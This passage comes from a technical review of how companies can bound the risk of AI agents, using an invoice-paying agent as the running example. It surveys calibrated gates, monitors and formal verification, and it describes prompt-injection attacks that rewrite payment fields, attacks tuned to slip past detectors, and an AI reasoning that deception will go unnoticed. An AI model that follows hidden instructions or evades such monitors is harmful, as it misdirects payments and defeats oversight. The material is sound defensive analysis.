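These tests were harsh because the models got at least 40% of the new cases wrong, so any valid gate would have had to withhold at least a third of them. A change in the company's invoices would probably be smaller, but the company's tolerance for errors is also much tighter. Suppose the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 5% after the company buys the German subsidiary, and the gate still catches 90% of wrong payments. Then 5 in 1,000 invoices would end in a wrong payment, five times the tolerance. The company should therefore measure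 μ on a sample of the new invoices before it lets the agent pay any of them alone.

Kotte also tried a threshold that adjusts itself after each observed outcome. When the data changed gradually, it exceeded the limit in one of 25 set-ups, compared with 15 for the fixed threshold. In the transfers between datasets, it failed as often as the fixed threshold, whatever the size of the adjustments. The printed formula would loosen the gate after errors, which may be a misprint but makes this comparison harder to interpret.

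If the company knows how the mix of invoices has changed, it can reweight the labelled cases. Feng, Du and colleagues give a formula that weights each labelled case by how much more common its kind has become, though they do not claim that this always restores the original guarantee. The largest of these weights replaces the added 1. If invoices with changed bank details rise from 1% to 4% of the total, each wrong one counts four times, and the minimum number of labelled payments rises from 999 to about 4,000. Reweighting also needs labelled cases of every kind, so it cannot help with German invoices if the company has no labelled ones.

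#### Learning only from what the gate lets through

Adapting a gate to unexpected changes requires knowing what would have happened in the cases it withheld. Kotte proves that if a company learns the outcomes only of released cases, and the cases may change in any way, no method can release anything and still guarantee staying within the limit at every moment. The company can find out whether a new kind of case is safe only by releasing some, and those may all fail.

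The problem is solvable with full feedback. Kotte tested a monitor that received the correct answer for every case, including those where it withheld an answer. The monitor released an answer only when the accumulated evidence supported it. It did not exceed the limit in any of the 16 transfers, and it still released 65% to 97% of answers on data where the limit was achievable.

The invoice company is unusual in that it can label withheld payments with almost no extra work. When the gate refers an invoice, a clerk works out the right payment anyway, and the company can compare it with the agent's proposal. To get full feedback, the company would also have to check the payments that the agent makes alone.

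### Separate limits for risky details

A payment request contains several fields, and some are more dangerous than others. An email may legitimately tell the agent how much a supplier is asking for, but hidden text in the email should never change the bank account. Rahman and colleagues point out that a risk limit averaged over all fields can hide failures in the dangerous ones.

If a type of field makes up a share r of all fields, a limit of α on the average failure rate allows a failure rate of up to α/r in that type. For example, if each payment request has ten fields and one is the account number, a limit of 1 in 1,000 over all fields allows a wrong account number in up to 1 in 100 payments.

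This also happened in their experiments. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, a gate with an average limit of 10% kept the overall violation rate to 2.9%. Yet it let through every attacked field that determined where an action would go.

Rahman and colleagues therefore sort fields by role, such as target, credential, command or content, and calibrate a separate threshold for each. The formula stays the same, except that n is the number of labelled fields with that role. Each label must record whether untrusted text changed the field against the user's intention. A rare role may not have enough labels. In their data, no calibration set had more than 22 credential fields, far fewer than the 99 needed for a 1% limit. They pooled credentials with other high-risk roles, but the limit then holds only for the group as a whole.

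With a limit of 1%, the gate let through violations in 0% to 0.3% of target fields, depending on which of six models ran the agent. But in the main comparison, the share of recorded tasks that agents completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the gate blocked every call containing a suspicious field. When the gate instead replaced suspicious values with trusted ones, agents completed 25.2%. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they do not show whether an agent would have found another way to finish the task.

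Replacing a suspicious value works well for invoices, because the company can substitute the account that the supplier has confirmed. Setting separate limits for different mistakes requires more labelled payments. If the company splits its tolerance equally between wrong accounts and all other wrong payments, each limit is 0.5 per 1,000. To show with 95% overall confidence that both limits hold, the company needs at least 7,376 labelled payments, each counting towards both limits. A single limit for all wrong payments would need at least 2,995.

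The method covers only field values. An agent that fills in every field correctly but pays an invoice twice would violate none of these limits. The guarantee also assumes that attacks in live use resemble those in the calibration data. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks that hid the inserted value from their detector. A simpler gate with a single fixed threshold then let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Their own method stayed within its 2% limit, but only after they recalibrated it on labelled examples of the new attack.

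### Harm from several actions together

An agent can cause harm through a series of actions that might each look acceptable alone. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that leaks private data by reading a private certificate, copying a detail into a note and later emailing the note outside the organisation.

Even if a gate identifies the final step as harmful, a limit on the share of harmful actions can be misleading. If every run has 100 actions and one of them causes a leak, only 1% of actions are harmful but every run ends in a leak. In one experiment, a gate calibrated on the share of harmful steps kept that share within its limit. But at three of four settings, the share of runs with harm was the same as with no gate (13.3% or 22.5%, depending on the setting).

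Their method, CARB, calibrates on whole runs instead. The company lists the events it regards as harmful, then replays each recorded run at every possible threshold, stopping before the first action that scores too high. If any listed event happened before the stop, the run counts as harmful. The threshold formula then applies with runs in place of payments. The actions within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

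G-CARB adds a filter that gives the scoring program only the earlier records that connect the proposed action to a private source, for example because the same account number appears in both. This roughly halved the records the program had to read and let agents complete more tasks at moderate limits. However, a random selection of the same size worked about as well, so most of the benefit in the main experiment came from giving the program fewer records. Choosing the connected records made a clear difference only in examples the researchers had constructed for the purpose.

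The researchers tested the method on 984 recorded runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, randomly splitting the runs into calibration and test halves 200 times. On average, the share of harmful runs stayed within every limit. At strict limits, the gates stopped almost every run, particularly for one of the models. The researchers had not independently checked how reliably their program recognised harmful events.

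CARB needs complete recordings of runs without a gate, with the time of each harmful event labelled. The invoice company can make these recordings with the payment service disconnected, and it needs at least 999 runs for a limit of 1 in 1,000. As with other replays of logged runs, the results match live use only if the agent cannot detect the gate before it stops a run.

The method suits harms such as paying the same invoice twice through two systems, where each payment looks correct on its own. It counts only the harms that the company thought to list in advance.

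### Limits that hold at every moment

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses two other weaknesses of a fixed threshold, which limits harm only on average and assumes that cases and models do not change. Its example is a hospital that updates its model every week and has agreed that at most 5% of released answers may fail a check. If too many of the hospital's first thousand answers fail, a good average over many hospitals does not keep it within that limit.

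Their gate uses the same kind of bet as the monitoring after launch, but in the opposite direction. It runs a separate bet for each of 15 candidate thresholds, and a bet grows when the evidence suggests that its threshold is safe. The gate releases no answers until at least one bet is large enough, then uses the loosest threshold whose bet has reached that size. This controls failures as a share of *released* answers, which CORA's formula does not.

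The cases need not be exchangeable, but a threshold that was once safe must remain safe, or the company has to restart the bets regularly. The proven limit is α plus an allowance that shrinks as the gate releases more answers. Khosravi and Huo put this allowance at 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points in their main tests, which would be far too much for an invoice limit of 0.1%.

Those tests used medical, legal, financial and other questions, with limits from 5% to 25%. The gate released about half of the answers on average and never exceeded a limit in 480 simulated streams. It also stayed within the limit in 16 further tests that presented the questions in deliberately difficult orders, but in nine of those it released no answers. The models only answered questions, so the results do not show how the method would work for agents that use tools.

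The method is slow when the limit is low. With the invoice tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% error shared among 15 thresholds, a threshold passes only when its bet has grown 300-fold. Khosravi and Huo's rule sizes each bet by how far the observed failure rate is below the limit. That gap cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, so the bets stay small, and a threshold would need about 5.7 million correct payments in a row to pass. If the company always placed the largest bet the rule permits, it would need about 11,400, or almost three months of invoices.

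The method also needs a verdict on every case, including those the gate does not release. Khosravi and Huo assume an automatic check that is always right, which the invoice company does not have. Their variant for expensive checks needs verdicts on only a random sample, but if 10% of cases are checked, certification can take up to ten times as long.

For the invoice company, a fixed threshold based on at least 2,995 labelled payments is more practical. The company can then recalibrate the threshold with fresh labels from the clerk's work on referred invoices and from a random sample of the payments the agent makes alone.

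## What formal verification requires and what it can prove

Formal verification aims for guarantees by proving properties of a system mathematically instead of sampling its behaviour. The payment cap offers this kind of guarantee, because the company knows without testing that no invoice will ever cost it more than 5,000 dollars. A calibrated gate still lets some wrong payments through, and the company can only limit how many.

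### The ingredients of a proof

A proof about an agent needs a specification, a model of the agent and a model of its environment. The specification states exactly what must or must not happen. The model of the agent describes what the agent might do, and the model of the environment describes how the company's software, its records and the outside world respond.

All three are simple for the payment cap. The specification is that the total paid for an invoice never exceeds 5,000 dollars. The model of the agent can be as pessimistic as possible: it may request any payment at any time. The environment is the payment service, which keeps a running total T for each invoice and makes a payment of x dollars only if

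T + x ≤ 5,000.

T starts at zero. If T is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the service either refuses and leaves T unchanged, or pays and raises T to an amount it has just checked against the limit. T therefore stays within the limit after any number of requests. This argument does not depend on the language model, so it still holds if the model is replaced or a fraudster takes it over.

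The proof relies on a model of the environment, which can be wrong. Suppose the agent sends two requests for 3,000 dollars at once. If the service reads T as zero for both before updating it, it pays 6,000 dollars. An agent that can enter one invoice under two numbers can pay 10,000, and one with access to a company credit card can bypass the service. Programmers can prevent all of this, for example by making the service handle one request at a time, but until they do, the proof doesn't hold for the real system.

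Formal verification cannot prove that an agent working only from company records will pay all genuine invoices and no fraudulent ones. Suppose a fraudster has replaced a supplier's account number in the database and sends an invoice that matches a real order. The records now look exactly as they would if the supplier had changed banks and sent the invoice itself. Even an agent with a better model would have to treat both cases alike, so it would either pay the fraudster or refuse a genuine supplier.

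The company can prove that the software follows a substitute rule, such as "pay only if the order, the goods receipt and the account number in the database all match the invoice". Whether such an invoice is genuine still depends on whether the warehouse counted the goods and whether somebody confirmed the account, and no proof about software can establish either.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends the approach from a single cap to whole agreements about what an agent may change. Before each requested operation runs, software checks a proof that it obeys the contract. As with the cap, this requires no model of the agent's reasoning. But the assumptions must cover every relevant change while the agent works, including those made by others, such as a clerk who pays the same invoice by hand.

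### Proofs about the neural network

A more ambitious goal is to prove that the model itself produces the right outputs. A network verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a desired property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A typical property is that an image keeps its label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. There are far too many of these altered images to test one by one.

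Verifiers usually start with a range of inputs and compute a range of possible values at each step of the network. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that treats them separately gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1, because the terms cannot both be positive. The verifier can establish this by checking negative and positive inputs separately, but n such splits can produce 2^n cases. Koohestani notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

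*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that shows the scale at which verifiers work. One benchmark is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the properties to prove involve changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Another benchmark uses transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its designers deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers, and they classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest language models in Kotte's tests of gates had 72 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the image classifier.

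Transformers are hard to verify because of a step called attention, in which the network scores each part of the input and converts the scores into weights. Every weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. If a verifier knows only the range of each score, the worst case always has each score at either the top or the bottom of its range. With 16 scores there are 65,536 such combinations, but the paper proves that checking 17 is enough.

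On the easy task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify for small networks from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same size of pixel change, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter bound at this step from the ranges alone, so further progress there requires information about how the scores change together.

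Even a much faster verifier would not be enough for the invoice agent. An engineer can define a set of similar images by how much each pixel may change, but the company would want to cover every way of wording the same invoice. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that no adequate mathematical model of such changes in meaning exists. The agent also runs its network once for every token it writes, with database replies in between, so the verifier would have to track the ranges through thousands of runs.

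The same work predicts that researchers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. They might prove, for example, that a one-letter typo in an invoice never changes the amount the model reads. That would be useful, but a model that consistently reads the wrong amount would also have this property.

A proof may also not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Under the contest's earlier rules, the organisers could in principle have accepted both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. They tightened the rules for 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts on borderline cases can still depend on how a computer carries out the calculation.

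### Proofs about the workflow

A company that cannot verify the model can still verify the process around it. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, describe processes in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, the rule that the invoice agent must not pay before checking the bank details is

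¬pay W check,

where ¬ means "not" and W means "until, if that ever happens".

Each agent in their framework has a goal and a strategy, which determines its next action after every possible history. The environment acts as another player and decides whatever the agents do not control. Software can then answer several questions:

- Does any strategy achieve the goal whatever the environment does, and if so, what is it?
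- Does every permitted strategy also obey some further rule?
- Has an agent just done something that no permitted strategy would have done?

The monitor can answer the last question during a live run. If the invoice agent pays without checking the bank details, the monitor raises an alarm at that payment and identifies the agent as responsible.

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with travel expenses. A traveller labels each claim as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler reviews the documents for customer-facing claims, while a manager decides on internal ones. If everyone pursues their own goal as well as they can, a traveller with poor documents labels the claim internal to avoid the handler's review.

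Every step here follows the process, which cannot check whether the label is correct. A company that lets an AI agent choose the label can likewise prove that each claim takes the route for its label, but not that the label is correct.

These proofs can also take a lot of computing time. In the worst case, the time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the specification and the goals, roughly as 2^(2^n), which is 65,536 steps for n = 4, about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 billion billion for n = 6. The company would therefore have good reason to keep its specification short. Once the software has built a monitor, the time needed to check a run grows only in proportion to the run's length, so most of the computing would happen before launch.

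The framework also assumes that agents observe everything that has happened. But the invoice agent sees only what the warehouse recorded, which may differ from what arrived.

#### Choices inside a step

*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the software company Semtation, describes a product that divides the work in a similar way. A process diagram determines when each step happens, and an agent determines how to carry out the steps assigned to it. The steps pass information to each other through shared variables, and the diagram's branches depend on these variables.

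The invoice company could draw a diagram that allows payment only if the variable "bank details confirmed" is true. But if the agent does the confirmation, it also sets the variable. If it sets the variable to "true" by mistake, the invoice goes to payment, as the diagram specifies. The proof then guarantees only that the agent marked the bank details as confirmed before payment, even if they weren't. To get a stronger guarantee, the company has to prevent the agent from setting the variable, for example by letting only a clerk set it after telephoning the supplier.

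#### Simpler checks at design time

Some mistakes in a workflow are easy to find before anyone runs it. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026), in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, cite an analysis of 1,642 agent runs in which 44.2% of the problems came from poor system design, such as ambiguous roles or instructions. They propose twelve rules that software can check on a diagram of the workflow. Three of them would apply directly to invoices:

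- The workflow must combine evidence from several sources before it changes a record. Otherwise an invoice that arrives by both email and post might lead to two payments.
- Strong actions must pass through a single decision point, so that no side route leads to a payment.
- An action must affect the party that the evidence is about. The payment should go to the supplier on the order, even if someone else sent the email.

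Their software found every fault in 48 test workflows, half of which had no faults, and did equally well on 168 versions with the same logic but a different layout. The researchers had created the faults by breaking the same twelve rules, so, as they acknowledge, the test shows that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules cover the mistakes designers really make.

The rules also do not cover prompts, the safety of individual tool calls or the model's behaviour. A workflow could satisfy all twelve rules while its agent follows instructions a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. The checks are still worth running, since they take little effort and a missing decision point is much easier to fix on a diagram than after a wrong payment.

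### Proofs about the runtime monitor

A runtime monitor intercepts each action the agent proposes, computes the state it would lead to, and allows it only if that state satisfies the policy. The payment cap is one such monitor, and it works because the service has the exact amounts. The company is less certain about other things that matter, such as whether an email contains hidden instructions, so some newer monitors calculate with probabilities.

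#### Models learned from past runs

Koohestani's monitor, AgentGuard, builds a model of an agent's behavior while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. Each time AgentGuard updates the model, a program called a model checker calculates quantities such as the highest probability of success or the expected number of steps to completion.

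Koohestani applied AgentGuard to an agent that repairs faulty programs. Once this agent had a hypothesis about a fault, it searched the code 75% of the time and looked for similar function calls the other 25%. A high expected number of steps could show that the agent was repeating the same steps, and the monitor could then stop it. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and developers have to define the states by hand.

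In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to predict harm. They collect runs in advance, describe each situation by a few yes-or-no statements, and count how often one situation follows another. During a live run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current situation, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

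Suppose the company's logs contain 40 invoices with unconfirmed bank details, and the agent paid four of them and asked for confirmation of the other 36. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count for each possible next situation, so that it never assigns a probability of zero to an event just because it is missing from the logs. It therefore estimates the chance of an unconfirmed payment as (4 + 1) / (40 + 2), or 11.9%. If the company requires a 90% chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes.

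Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household robot that used GPT-4o-mini. It could either stop the robot or warn it and let it reconsider:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

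The robot kept most of its usefulness when it was warned, while the strictest setting had a low rate of harm partly because it stopped almost everything. In a simulated driving system, the monitor warned of every violation in advance. It gave no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but at 50% it gave false alarms in 75% of safe cases.

ProbGuard can guarantee that its estimate is probably close to the true value, but these experiments did not meet the conditions. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formulas required between 185 and 1,016 runs per driving model, and between 530 and about 100,000 per household model. Wang and colleagues used 30, to test whether the monitor was useful with little data. Even the guarantee would not help with the invoice claim, because an error of 10 percentage points is 100 times the company's tolerance.

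More runs would not correct a badly chosen set of situations. Suppose the agent pays unconfirmed invoices whenever the supplier marks them as urgent, and never otherwise. If the model does not record urgency, it gives every unconfirmed invoice the same 11.9% risk, although the true risk is close to either 0 or 100%. A fraudster would mark every invoice as urgent, so the risk of paying a fraudulent one would be close to 100%. The model checker would not detect this, because its calculation applies only to the learned model. Wang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover a poor choice of situations.

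#### Worst-case bounds from detector errors

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, propose a monitor that does not need to predict the agent at all. Most of them work at Google or Google DeepMind. The monitor looks only at what the agent has already done and the action it now proposes:

1. Engineers measure how often each uncertain tool fails, such as a program that removes confidential details from files. They test it on labelled examples and compute a Clopper–Pearson limit. Classifiers supply a probability, or a range, for facts about particular documents.
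2. Engineers write a rule for how each tool passes on risk. A copy of a confidential file is confidential, and a merged file is confidential if either source was. A redacted file is still confidential if the original was and the redaction failed.
3. As the agent works, the monitor applies these rules and records how each file depends on earlier ones.
4. Before a risky action, such as sending a file to an outsider, the monitor calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with all the limits. It blocks the action if this exceeds a threshold.

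The last step makes no assumption that errors are independent. In one of their examples, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of containing confidential information, and the second 0.25. A simple monitor that checks each message against a threshold of 0.5 lets both through. But the policy forbids sending the text if either message is confidential, and the probability of that depends on how the two risks are related:

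| Relationship between the risks | Probability that at least one message is confidential |
|---|---|
| The second is confidential only when the first is | 0.45 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59 |
| Never both confidential | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

The monitor uses 0.70 and blocks the action. The block may be unnecessary, since the true probability could be as low as 0.45, but the monitor never underestimates the risk as long as its inputs are correct. Engineers who know more about how the two risks are related can add that information to the monitor. For example, if they know that the risks tend to occur together, the worst case falls to 0.59.

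A longer example shows how the rules combine. The agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, and tries to email the merged file. There is a 90% chance that A is confidential, a 20% chance that B is, and a 10% chance that the redaction fails. The redacted file is confidential only if A was confidential and the redaction failed, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Adding the 20% for B gives a worst-case probability of 30% that the merged file is confidential. If all the errors were independent, that probability would be 27.2%, and a monitor that blocks actions at 30% would let the email through.

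The difference can be much larger when a company relies on repeated checks. If two detectors each miss 1% of forged invoices, the monitor uses 1 in 100 as the chance that both miss the same forgery, because they may share a blind spot. The chance would be 1 in 10,000 if the detectors failed independently, but Butler and Finelli warned against making that assumption about separately written programs.

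#### Making the calculation fast enough

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts. With 40 facts there are about a trillion combinations, too many to examine before each action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers. Every real combination of risks satisfies these simplified conditions, but so do some impossible ones. The highest risk under the simplified conditions is therefore at least as high as the true worst case.

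They tested the method on recorded runs of agents that use a computer's command line and other tools. On the command-line runs, at overall risk thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it compared with the alternatives as follows:

| Method | Unsafe actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each fact | 70% to 94% | 97% to 100% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60% to 70% | 100% |
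| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97% to 98% |
| The new method | 100% | 100% |

The new method took about 0.2 seconds per run, compared with one second for Praline. On a second set of agent runs it took 0.3 seconds, compared with seven.

These figures show that the fast calculation closely matches the exact one on short runs. They do not show how many leaks the monitor would prevent, because an action counted as unsafe if the exact worst-case calculation put its risk above the threshold, whether or not anything confidential would have leaked. The evaluation also used randomly generated detector probabilities and left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation was too slow.

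#### What the bound assumes

The most important assumption is that attackers cannot change how often the detectors fail. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest this could be justified if the detectors handle only material from trusted sources or are robust to deliberate manipulation, but do not test whether either condition holds in practice.

Invoices come from outside the company, so the first justification does not apply. Once a fraudster finds a forgery that the detector misses and keeps sending it, the measured error rate no longer holds, and the bound is false even though the calculation is correct.

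The bound also gets looser as runs get longer. If ten sources each carry a risk of 0.1 and the agent merges them all, the worst-case risk is 1, and the monitor has to block the action. To keep the worst-case risk at 1 in 1,000 across ten sources, the company would need a detector that misses at most 1 bad source in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to test the detector on about 30,000 labelled bad sources without a miss. The final guarantee would also hold only with 95% confidence, because the proof relies on this statistical limit on the miss rate.

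Finally, someone has to write a rule for every tool. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but many agents write and run their own programs, which nobody can describe in advance. The invoice agent is easier to cover because it needs only a few tools and the company can block it from running programs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from payment limits to everything a powerful AI system might do to the world. Dalrymple and colleagues set out this programme, called guaranteed safe AI, in 2024. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, it combines a safety specification, a "world model" of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

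The main argument for the programme is that testing becomes impractical for the worst harms. The company would need 15 million clean runs to bound the risk of a corrupted supplier database, and no number of runs can show that an event will never happen. A proof is no harder for a rare harm than for a common one. A proof that covers everything the system could do also holds even if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

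*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its research priorities, along with guarantees that hold only with a stated probability. It also suggests having AI systems turn what they have learned into ordinary program code, which people can verify. This would work only for some skills. A physicist can write a program that steers a rocket, but not one that captures how she recognises her mother. Similarly, an invoice agent could turn its rule for comparing amounts into code, but probably not how it recognises suspicious invoices.

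The strongest objection is that the world model may be fundamentally wrong. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that a policy can then pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality. Its example is an AI system that underestimates how likely it is to be caught deceiving people, so deception appears to be the best policy in its model. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that formal world models are still difficult to build.

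Supporters reply in two ways. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* narrows the task so that the model has to describe only the quantities in the contract and the tools that can change them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and that they detect and correct departures from the specification as they work. It cites earlier research in which the error of a learned model could be measured, but the complete system is still a proposal.

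Another objection is that any set of rules will be too strict. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents its title as an impossibility theorem for software that controls what AI agents may do. A checker that never approves an unsafe program must therefore reject some safe ones. This is a serious problem for a system that has to act alone, but the invoice company can send rejected cases to a clerk.

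The objection about world models is correct, but how much it matters depends on the property. If a proof rules out a harm whenever its assumptions hold, then

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails).

The proof of the payment cap mainly assumes that all payments go through the service. The company can check this for every payment by comparing its bank statements with the service's log, and it can close any other route it finds. A proof that the agent pays only genuine invoices would have to assume that the company's records are true. To check that, the company would have to call suppliers and count deliveries, which is the same work as checking the payments themselves.

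## Whether the missing bound keeps agents out of business processes

Bounds and proofs matter less if companies authorise agents without them. If organisations keep agents out of their processes because nobody can bound what an agent will do, we would expect approvers to reject agents for that reason and few agents to be in use. Evidence from interviews and surveys supports only part of this prediction.

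### Evidence that approvers turn agents down

The most direct evidence comes from Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia. They report that many agents never get beyond experiments because risk assessors will not authorise behaviour they can neither characterise nor guarantee. Companies usually respond by narrowing the range of actions open to the agent.

The report draws on conversations with selected people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. It thanks ten people for describing industry practice, but gives no count of how many agents stalled or for what reasons. Accounts from ten well-placed people can establish that this bottleneck exists, but not how common it is or how it compares with other obstacles.

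The agents that Reid and colleagues found in use fit this account. Inside companies, agents mostly do work that a person can review or a program can verify, such as writing code. Agents that deal with outsiders have narrow, high-volume jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear whether flexible, highly autonomous agents have any viable use with outsiders yet.

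They also point out that consumers can approve their own agents without asking a risk department, a step that slows organisations down. This suggests that internal approval holds agents back. But consumers also have no auditors, regulators or shareholders to answer to, so missing guarantees may explain only part of the difference.

*Agentic Business Process Management*, an earlier interview study by Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025), asked 22 people who manage or automate business processes in various industries what they would want before letting agents into a process. The interviewees expected agents to save time, reduce errors and handle more work without a matching increase in staff. They also worried about biased or opaque decisions, cyberattacks, job losses, and staff relying too much on agents.

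The participants would let an agent do low-risk work such as preparing data by itself, but they wanted people to oversee critical decisions. Some suggested starting with simple tasks and granting more autonomy as trust grows. One would not accept agents that change source systems or install applications on their own. Such an approver would probably require the invoice agent to get a clerk's consent before each payment.

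However, none of the 22 had practical experience with agentic AI, and only ten knew the term. Their answers describe what they expected to find acceptable in 2025, not decisions about real agents. They stressed the need for clear rules, audit logs, defined responsibilities and staff training rather than a limit on the failure rate.

Projects can also stall for reasons unrelated to guarantees. Vu and colleagues cite earlier research on robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed series of steps, such as copying figures from one program to another. It found that 30% to 50% of initial projects failed during implementation, mostly because of technical limitations. A reviewer can read this software's rules in full, so unpredictable behaviour cannot explain those failures. If 40% of agent projects stalled, that would be no worse than the failure rate for software that behaves predictably.

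In *Agentic Business Process Management*, a research manifesto that shares its main title with the interview study, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) agree that software built on language models is hard to test and debug. They propose "framed autonomy", in which an agent chooses its own actions within limits set by the business process, rather than concluding that companies should keep such software out. They give no data on whether this works, and they call for studies to test their assumptions.

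### Evidence that companies use agents anyway

Agents are already widespread in the financial sector, according to a survey in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the 352 financial firms surveyed, 52% were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at later stages that the survey calls "scaling" or "transforming". The share actively adopting was 57% among the 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 45% among the 149 traditional institutions.

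These figures show that some organisations will use agents before anybody can guarantee their behaviour. The lack of a guarantee may still keep some firms from moving beyond pilots. More than half of the firms that had adopted agents were still piloting them, but a single survey cannot show whether those pilots had stalled or had only just begun.

The survey's headline figures also do not show how many of these agents act alone. The most common uses of AI of any kind were process automation (79% of firms), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each), and customer support (74%). A firm whose agent drafts charts for an analyst counts as an adopter, but its agent cannot lose money the way the invoice agent can. The IDC survey that found agents in production in 24% of finance departments also found that people often stayed involved in the decisions.

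Some agents do carry out execution tasks without asking for approval. Reid and colleagues mention help-desk agents from the company Moveworks that reset passwords and give employees access to software. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has tried out agents that detect an outage and move network functions to working hardware. Staff can reverse a mistaken password reset within minutes, and during an outage waiting for approval may do more harm than an occasional error. Staff cannot reverse a payment to the wrong account as easily, and waiting for approval would do less harm than the mistaken payment.

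*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) objects to companies releasing agents without adequate guarantees. It argues that current evaluations measure how an agent behaves in a test, but not whether a company has enough evidence to release and govern it. This objection would be unnecessary if missing guarantees reliably kept agents out of business processes.

Firms also have other reasons to hold back. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of financial firms, and 49% of traditional institutions, named data availability and quality as an obstacle to adopting AI. Data quality and access to skilled staff were already the two main barriers in the centre's 2020 survey, before agents based on language models existed. More than half of the firms, and 76% of large institutions, found it hard to measure what AI is worth to them. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites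 research in which 30% of financial firms called poor or fragmented data their largest obstacle.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 70% of firms named false or unreliable outputs as a risk of AI, and 55% named the loss of human oversight. But 52% were adopting agents, so many firms must have gone ahead despite these worries.

To measure how much the missing bound matters, researchers would have to follow agent projects from pilot to release, record the reason for each refusal, and check whether projects with a bound were approved more often. Until someone does this, the evidence best supports the narrower claim that behaviour nobody can characterise makes companies reluctant to let agents act alone where mistakes are expensive and hard to reverse, but does not keep agents out of business processes.

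### What approvers use instead of a bound

A company can limit its losses without knowing how often its agent fails. Suppose it opens a separate bank account for the invoice agent, puts 20,000 dollars in it and allows no overdraft. If the agent has no other way to move money, the company can lose at most 20,000 dollars in wrong payments, even if every payment is wrong. The approver has to check the account's settings but does not need a failure probability.

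Other controls limit the cost of a failure, catch it before the money leaves, or shorten the time in which failures can add up. To compare them, suppose the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, ten times the tolerance, and nobody knows. Suppose also that each wrong payment loses the maximum the agent may pay, and that a clerk costs 40 dollars an hour and needs ten minutes per invoice, which comes to about 6.67 dollars per invoice.

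| Control | Average loss per year | Highest possible loss per year | Clerk's time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5,000 dollars per invoice | 2.5 million dollars | 250 million dollars | None |
| The same, plus a daily limit of 200,000 dollars | 2.5 million dollars | 73 million dollars | None |
| Agent pays only the 30,000 smallest invoices, with a limit of 500 dollars each | 150,000 dollars | 15 million dollars | 133,000 dollars |
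| Three-day hold that catches half of all wrong payments | 1.25 million dollars | 250 million dollars | Little |
| Clerk approves every payment and catches 80% of wrong ones | 500,000 dollars | 250 million dollars | 333,000 dollars |

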